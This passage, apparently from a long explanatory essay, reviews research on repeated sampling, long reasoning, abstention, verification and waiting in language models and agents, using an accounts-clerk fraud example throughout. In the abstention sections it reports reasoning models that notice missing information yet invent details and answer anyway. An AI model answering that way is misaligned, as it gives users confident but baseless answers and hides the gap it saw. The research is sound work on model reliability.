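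The clerk's payment illustrates both points. Suppose 80% of requests are genuine, and each run approves a genuine request 90% of the time and a fraudulent one 30% of the time. As before, a correct payment gains $1,000 and a wrong one loses $9,000. The table gives the expected value per request when the runs err independently and when every run approves the same 30% of fraudulent requests and rejects the rest.

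| Pay if | Independent errors | Frauds fool all runs or none |
|---|---|---|
| A single run approves | $180 | $180 |
| At least 3 of 5 approve | $500 | $253 |
| At least 4 of 5 approve | $679 | $195 |
| All 5 approve | $468 | −$68 |

If the runs' errors are independent, the clerk should require four approvals. If the frauds fool every run, stricter rules reject genuine payments without stopping any more frauds, so the clerk should use a simple majority. A careful forgery is likely to fool every run, because they all read the same convincing email.

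### Where one long trace does better

Separate runs can't build on each other's work. *Let Me Think!* (2025) studied problems about whether a path connects two points in a network. A model has to follow the path link by link, and voting among reasoning traces that all stopped halfway doesn't complete it. One long trace could do as well as exponentially many short ones. But once traces were long enough, lengthening them further brought diminishing returns, and adding more traces became the better use of tokens.

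*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar limit on tasks with many steps. With the same number of tokens, voting among Gemma 3's direct answers at each step helped slightly, but much less than letting the model reason. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) adds that once a model has solved the easy problems by repeated sampling, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation.

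*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) makes the broadest claim for long deliberation. It compared three, six or nine separate traces with the same number of successive steps, in which the model reviewed and continued its earlier work. The successive steps did better in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. In the most extreme case, a large Qwen3 model solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems with six successive steps and 30.0% with six separate traces.

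However, the design favoured the successive steps. Each separate trace had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while six successive steps could use 24,576 tokens on one solution. Competition problems often take more than 4,096 tokens, so many separate traces may have reached the limit before finishing. This could explain why the average advantage of successive steps was about 19 points on the competition problems but only about 5 on graduate-level science questions.

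*L1* (2025) also found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning with the same number of tokens. It studied models trained to reason to a requested length rather than forced past their natural stopping point, which may be why its results differ from those of the "Wait" experiment. Voting still improved every reasoning model the paper tested, in some cases by more than 10%.

These results suggest combining the two approaches by letting each run reason until it stops by itself, then using any remaining budget for more runs. The budget is rarely the limit for a single important decision. A model can also read its own separate answers and write a new one. In *Learning to Refine* (2025), this was consistently better than a single attempt.

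### Several plans and one action

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separate attempts on tasks where actions can't be undone. Low-cost models working in simulated apps either acted directly or drafted two or four plans and carried out only the one they chose.

Drafting several plans lowered the success rate by more than 4 points on average over five models. But much of this drop came from breakdowns in the procedure, such as missing plans or choices in the wrong format. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage on 159 of 160 tasks, so its results can't show whether comparing plans helps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by far the most successful of the five, completed 78 tasks directly, 82 with two plans and 81 with four, so comparing plans made no clear difference for it. The models also planned at low reasoning effort, so careful planning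 remains untested.

Reviewing its own work after every two steps hurt DeepSeek's performance, and the model completed only 55 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, completed 148 in a single attempt without any of these procedures.

Yang and colleagues found that writing separate answers worked better than revising a single one on mathematics problems, where a bad attempt could be discarded. Having a model write three answers and choose among them raised accuracy by 4.0 points on average (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.7). Having it critique and revise a single answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the two models that could do so, a gain that could be due to chance.

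### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated runs can also show when a recommendation is unreliable. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of telling right answers from wrong ones: agreement between runs, the model's stated confidence, and the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for three open reasoning models. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

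| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 run | Agreement, 8 runs | Average of both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (part of humanities) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Asking twice and using both signals was better than asking eight times and counting only votes, except in law, where no signal was very reliable. The average is useful for ranking answers, but it isn't a calibrated probability that the clerk could compare with a threshold of 0.9.

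Agents that act differently from run to run also fail more often. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. When a model used the same tools in much the same order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it didn't. Hard tasks explain part of this gap, because they cause both inconsistency and failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) therefore looked at easy tasks separately. Three of four models were still 7 to 17 points more accurate when they behaved consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no difference and was right more than 90% of the time either way.

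Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that some are wrong. If three runs recommend paying and two recommend refusing, at least two of the five are wrong, but all five may be wrong even if they agree. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), an agent answered 62 of 94 questions correctly in at least 80% of runs. On another 21, it gave the same wrong answer in most runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes a study in which GPT-4.1 answered a set of hard science questions and was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

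## When should a model stop thinking and decline, check or wait?

When repeated runs of a model disagree about whether to pay the supplier, the accounts clerk can refuse to pay, phone the supplier or wait a day instead of following the majority. A useful model would identify when one of these options is better than acting on its best guess, but reasoning training has made some models worse at declining to answer, the simplest alternative to guessing.

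### Answering questions that have no answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models a large mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions lack necessary information, such as one from a dog's owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers counted any response that didn't answer directly as an abstention, including "I don't know" and partial answers that pointed out what the question left open.

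Two of the models were reasoning versions of ordinary chat models, so their results can be compared directly with the originals.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Its reasoning version (R1-Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Its reasoning version (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions abstained about a third less often than the originals. The average fall was 24 percentage points, not 24% as the paper states.

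A larger reasoning budget did not make the models cautious again. When s1.1's budget was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it declined no more of the unanswerable ones on one set of mathematics problems and fewer on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent trend. It declined 63% of the unanswerable graduate-level science questions at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, and on two mathematics sets the effort setting made little difference.

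Overall, o1 declined about as often as the ordinary chat models, so reasoning training doesn't always make a model decline less often. The method may also exaggerate the drop for s1.1, because the experimenters ended its reasoning by appending the words "Final Answer:", which could prompt an answer.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The models often point out the problem in their reasoning traces. In one case, the experimenters had deleted all but the last sentence of a question, which asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding when it was 3 metres above the ground. In its trace, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and picked 6√2 metres per second from the list of options.

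In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open models would decline to answer 1,000 unsolvable mathematics problems. When a model failed to decline, it had either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The researchers interrupted the repetitive traces at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of these cases, the model could correctly reply "I don't know". Since a model interrupted many times might say this once by luck, they also asked it to explain why the problem was unsolvable, and it often could.

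They then monitored each model's internal activity for signs that it had recognized an unsolvable problem, and intervened to make it more likely to decline. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell from 66.5% to 65.0%. A cruder existing method, which cuts reasoning short, raised a smaller model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 56.3% but lowered its accuracy on solvable problems from 69.7% to 62.7%.

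### Training models to decline

If models detect that information is missing but answer anyway, their reasoning training may be part of the cause. This training usually rewards final answers that a program can check, and a model trained only on answerable questions is never rewarded for declining an unanswerable one.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested a different reward on four small models. They first found that the models needed at most about a quarter of a trace to notice that information was missing. Their reward therefore penalizes whatever comes after that point. If a trace has n sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence k, then

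reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Suppose a model identifies the gap at sentence 10 of its trace and correctly declines. It scores 0.625 if the trace is 40 sentences long and 0.917 if it is 12 sentences long.

Models trained with this reward declined unanswerable questions more often. The paper's abstract reports an average increase of 14.7%, while its results section reports 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the models' traces became 44% shorter.

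However, rewarding correct responses alone also made the models decline more often, even though their traces on unanswerable questions stayed nearly as long as before (1,170 tokens versus 1,261). About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every version of the reward gave credit for declining them, which probably mattered more than the shorter reasoning. The result supports the view that training is part of the cause, though it comes only from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

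Tsvilodub and colleagues also told the models that a task was very important and to reason in detail. Before the new training, this prompt lengthened their reasoning by 160 tokens on answerable questions and by 293 on unanswerable ones, where more thinking could not help.

Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the model can't infer from the prompt or from what it learned in training, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests on obscure facts. If the clerk's documents would read the same for a genuine supplier and a thief, new evidence is needed to tell them apart.

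### What a check is worth

New evidence usually costs something. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for it:

value of checking = expected value of the best action after seeing the result − expected value of the best action now − cost of the check.

A check is worthless if no result could change the action. If the manager will insist on paying no matter what the supplier says on the phone, the clerk has no reason to call. The value of computation has the same form, so more thinking is also worthless if no conclusion could change the action.

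With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 9, and an 80% chance that the bank details are genuine, declining is still worth 0 and paying now is worth −1. With a perfect check, the clerk pays in the 80% of cases where the details are genuine and refuses in the rest, which is worth 0.8 minus the cost of the check. In general, if the details are genuine with probability p, the gain is G and the loss is L, a perfect check improves on the better of paying now and declining by the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, before its cost.

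| Probability that the details are genuine | Pay now | Check first | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.0 | 0.80 − cost | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.90 − cost | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 − cost | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 − cost | 0.09 |

The check is worth most at the threshold of 0.9, where the clerk is indifferent between paying and refusing. Above the threshold, the check looks less worthwhile as confidence rises, so overconfidence can lead the clerk both to pay wrongly and to skip the check. Suppose a check costs 0.5, the true probability is 0.80, and long reasoning has led the model to state 0.95. Checking first then appears to have an expected value of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for paying immediately, so the clerk pays without checking. At the true probability, the expected value is −1 for paying immediately and 0.3 for checking first.

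### Imperfect checks and irreversible actions

Most checks can be wrong. Suppose 80% of requests are genuine, a correct payment is worth 1, and a wrong payment loses L. A database lookup costs 0.1 and gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the details are genuine. It correctly confirms 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all requests and wrongly confirms 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Paying only after a confirmation is therefore worth 0.72 − 0.02L − 0.1, while paying without a lookup is worth 0.8 − 0.2L. The clerk should pay without checking if L is below 1, check if L is between 1 and 31, and refuse without checking if L is above 31. If L is above 36, paying isn't justified even after a confirmation.

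Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that this pattern holds under fairly general conditions. They study agents that rely on stored information, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use that address to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address seems equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check based on reliability alone.

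One method lists the facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could be worth its cost. In ToolSandbox, a simulation in which agents use tools such as messaging, it cut the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a version that didn't adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. Both versions blocked every harmful action that depended on a wrong fact and let every safe one through. Checking everything still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, probably because some facts in the simulation could not be checked and some checks gave wrong results. An agent therefore needs to be able to decline as well as check.

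These figures cover only the errors the method was designed to catch. When Wang and colleagues included mistakes in the agent's plans, 7.0% of runs still ended in harm. In a second simulation, where they could apply only part of the method, it reduced checking costs by 21.3% but let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases.

When an agent pauses, its next step should depend on what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If a required detail is missing, such as when a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much, the agent should ask for it. If the agent can't confirm a fact, it should run one limited check, then continue or hand the task to a person. If nobody has approved a binding commitment, it should explain the consequences and ask for approval. Ordinary benchmarks discourage these responses. One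 agent test cited in the paper gives zero both to an agent that declines and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left the agent usable in 75–92% of the scenarios where the action was authorized. The other 9–12.5% of hazardous actions got through, which is a high rate if the action is a large payment.

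Some checks require no judgment. In *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), a simple program inspected computer commands before an agent ran them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Checking only that a command was well formed and that the program it named existed caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms. When an agent specifies a code edit by line number and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupts the file 99.1% of the time. If the agent instead quotes the exact text to replace and that text is no longer there, the edit fails and the agent can try again.

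Such checks show only that an action will do what it specifies. A bank's software can detect a mistyped account number, but the same check will accept a thief's account number because it is valid.

### What agents do with more effort

A higher effort setting may make an agent check more, depending on the task. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four effort settings and classified its reasoning by purpose. As effort rose, the share spent drawing conclusions from information it already had fell or stayed about the same on every set of tasks. The activity that grew most was verifying results in software repair, looking things up in customer service, and interpreting tool output in two other sets of tasks.

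This apparent move towards evidence was in what the model reasoned about, while the mix of actions it took changed comparatively little. In customer service, the number of turns hardly rose with effort, so the model probably did most of its extra reasoning between the same steps. In software repair, the agent took more turns as effort rose. The success rate across all tasks rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, with no measurable further gain at maximum effort.

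GPT-5.5 did search more at high effort in the forecasting test *FutureSim*, so the effect of effort on searching varies by model and task. Someone who wants a fact checked should ask for the check explicitly, then look in the record of the agent's actions to see whether it was done.

### When waiting has value

Sometimes a decision-maker can get the evidence by waiting, without running a check. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, after learning more about what it is worth. This additional benefit of preserving the area is called option value.

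Suppose the clerk accurately estimates a 0.95 probability that the bank details are genuine. Paying now has an expected value of 0.5. If the clerk will find out tomorrow whether the details are genuine, waiting is worth 0.95 minus the loss from the delay, so the clerk should wait if that loss is less than 0.45. So a positive expected value is not enough reason to act today when acting tomorrow is still possible. If the delay causes no loss but there is a chance h that the opportunity will disappear overnight, waiting is worth 0.95(1 − h), which is more than paying now if h is below 47%.

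Waiting has no option value if no new information will arrive. Leaving a model to reason overnight about the same emails doesn't usefully keep a choice open, since the clerk could ask for the same reasoning today.

Waiting can also be irreversible itself. A discount expires, a seller accepts another offer, or a patient's infection spreads while the doctor waits for a test. In these cases, declining isn't worth 0. If declining causes a loss D, acting is better when

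pG − (1 − p)L > −D, which gives p > (L − D)/(L + G).

With G = 1, L = 9 and D = 2, the threshold for acting falls from 0.9 to 0.7. At a probability of 0.8, acting is better than declining, with an expected value of −1 rather than −2. A perfect check that arrives in time would be better than either, at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minus any loss from checking. A model that treats delay as safe will get such cases wrong, as Haiku did when it output a request to continue after the time for further laboratory measurements had run out.

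### Abandoning a line of reasoning

A model can also decline partway through its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate, at each token, the probability that the reasoning will end in a right answer, which Zhou, Rong and Lin called the verdict. The model stops and declines when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining.

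On their scale, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention something in between. Adding 9 to each of the clerk's payoffs of 1, −9 and 0 and dividing by 10 converts them to this scale, giving 1, 0 and 0.9. With these payoffs, the model should abandon a trace once its chance of success drops below 0.9. If the estimates are perfect, this rule does at least as well on average as always answering, because the model abstains only when abstaining is worth more than continuing.

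The estimates in the experiments were imperfect but useful. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 43% of the time when it answered everything. When the rule made it abstain on 90% of problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best competing method. The accuracy of Phi-3, a weaker model, rose from 16% to 64%. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, Qwen's remaining answers would gain an average of 0.10 points each. Phi-3's would lose an average of 2.6, so answering only the most promising tenth of problems was still not selective enough for that model.

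The rule suits a firm that wants to save tokens more than it suits someone with one important decision. Suppose a trace has a 0.85 chance of success, and the next step will either raise this to 1 or lower it to 0.7, with equal probability. Abstaining now yields 0.9. If the model continues, it can still abstain after a bad step, so it gets 1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, an average of 0.95. Davidov and colleagues recognize this "option value of waiting" when they compare their rule with ones that decide later. When tokens are cheap, it is better to let the trace finish and then decide whether to decline, provided that the longer reasoning doesn't inflate the estimated chance of success.

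### Guarantees for many cases and for one

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, let the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of a confidence threshold. Their system stops a trace when the model is confident enough, and also when its confidence isn't rising fast enough to make success likely. It sets both thresholds using a sample of questions with known answers. For the first kind of stop, let R be the share of all questions on which the model stops confidently with a wrong answer, and let ε be the limit that the user sets. The guarantee is

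P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance that the sample was misleading.

The system should add a safety margin that depends on the sample size when it picks a threshold, because a threshold that kept errors below ε in the sample may have done so by luck. In tests with 50 sample problems from mathematics competitions, thresholds chosen without this margin often led to too many errors on new problems, and adding the margin fixed this.

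We can calculate the number of cases required for a simple version, in which a fixed rule makes no errors in n past cases. We can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most ε if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The clerk, who needs an error rate below 10%, would need 29 similar cases without a mistake. If the loss were 99 times the gain, the limit would be 1%, and the clerk would need 299 cases.

Even with enough cases, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. Suppose a system handles 950 routine payments and 50 unusual ones. If it is wrong on 1% of the routine payments and 80% of the unusual ones, its overall error rate is (9.5 + 40)/1,000 = 4.95%, within a limit of 5%. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, acting on the system's answer is worth an average of 0.9 for a routine payment but 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 for an unusual one, so the 5% limit doesn't protect someone who faces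 an unusual payment.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. *Conformal Thinking* stayed within its limits when calibrated on mathematics and tested on science, or the reverse. But the threshold for stalled reasoning worked less well when the sample traces were short and the new ones long. Fraud is a harder test because a thief designs the request to look like payments the clerk has approved before.

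An average of past cases is still the right place to start when nothing distinguishes the present case from them. But important one-time decisions often have a feature that few past cases share, such as a much larger sum or a supplier's first change of bank in ten years. The clerk can get evidence about this particular payment by calling the supplier on the number from an old invoice.
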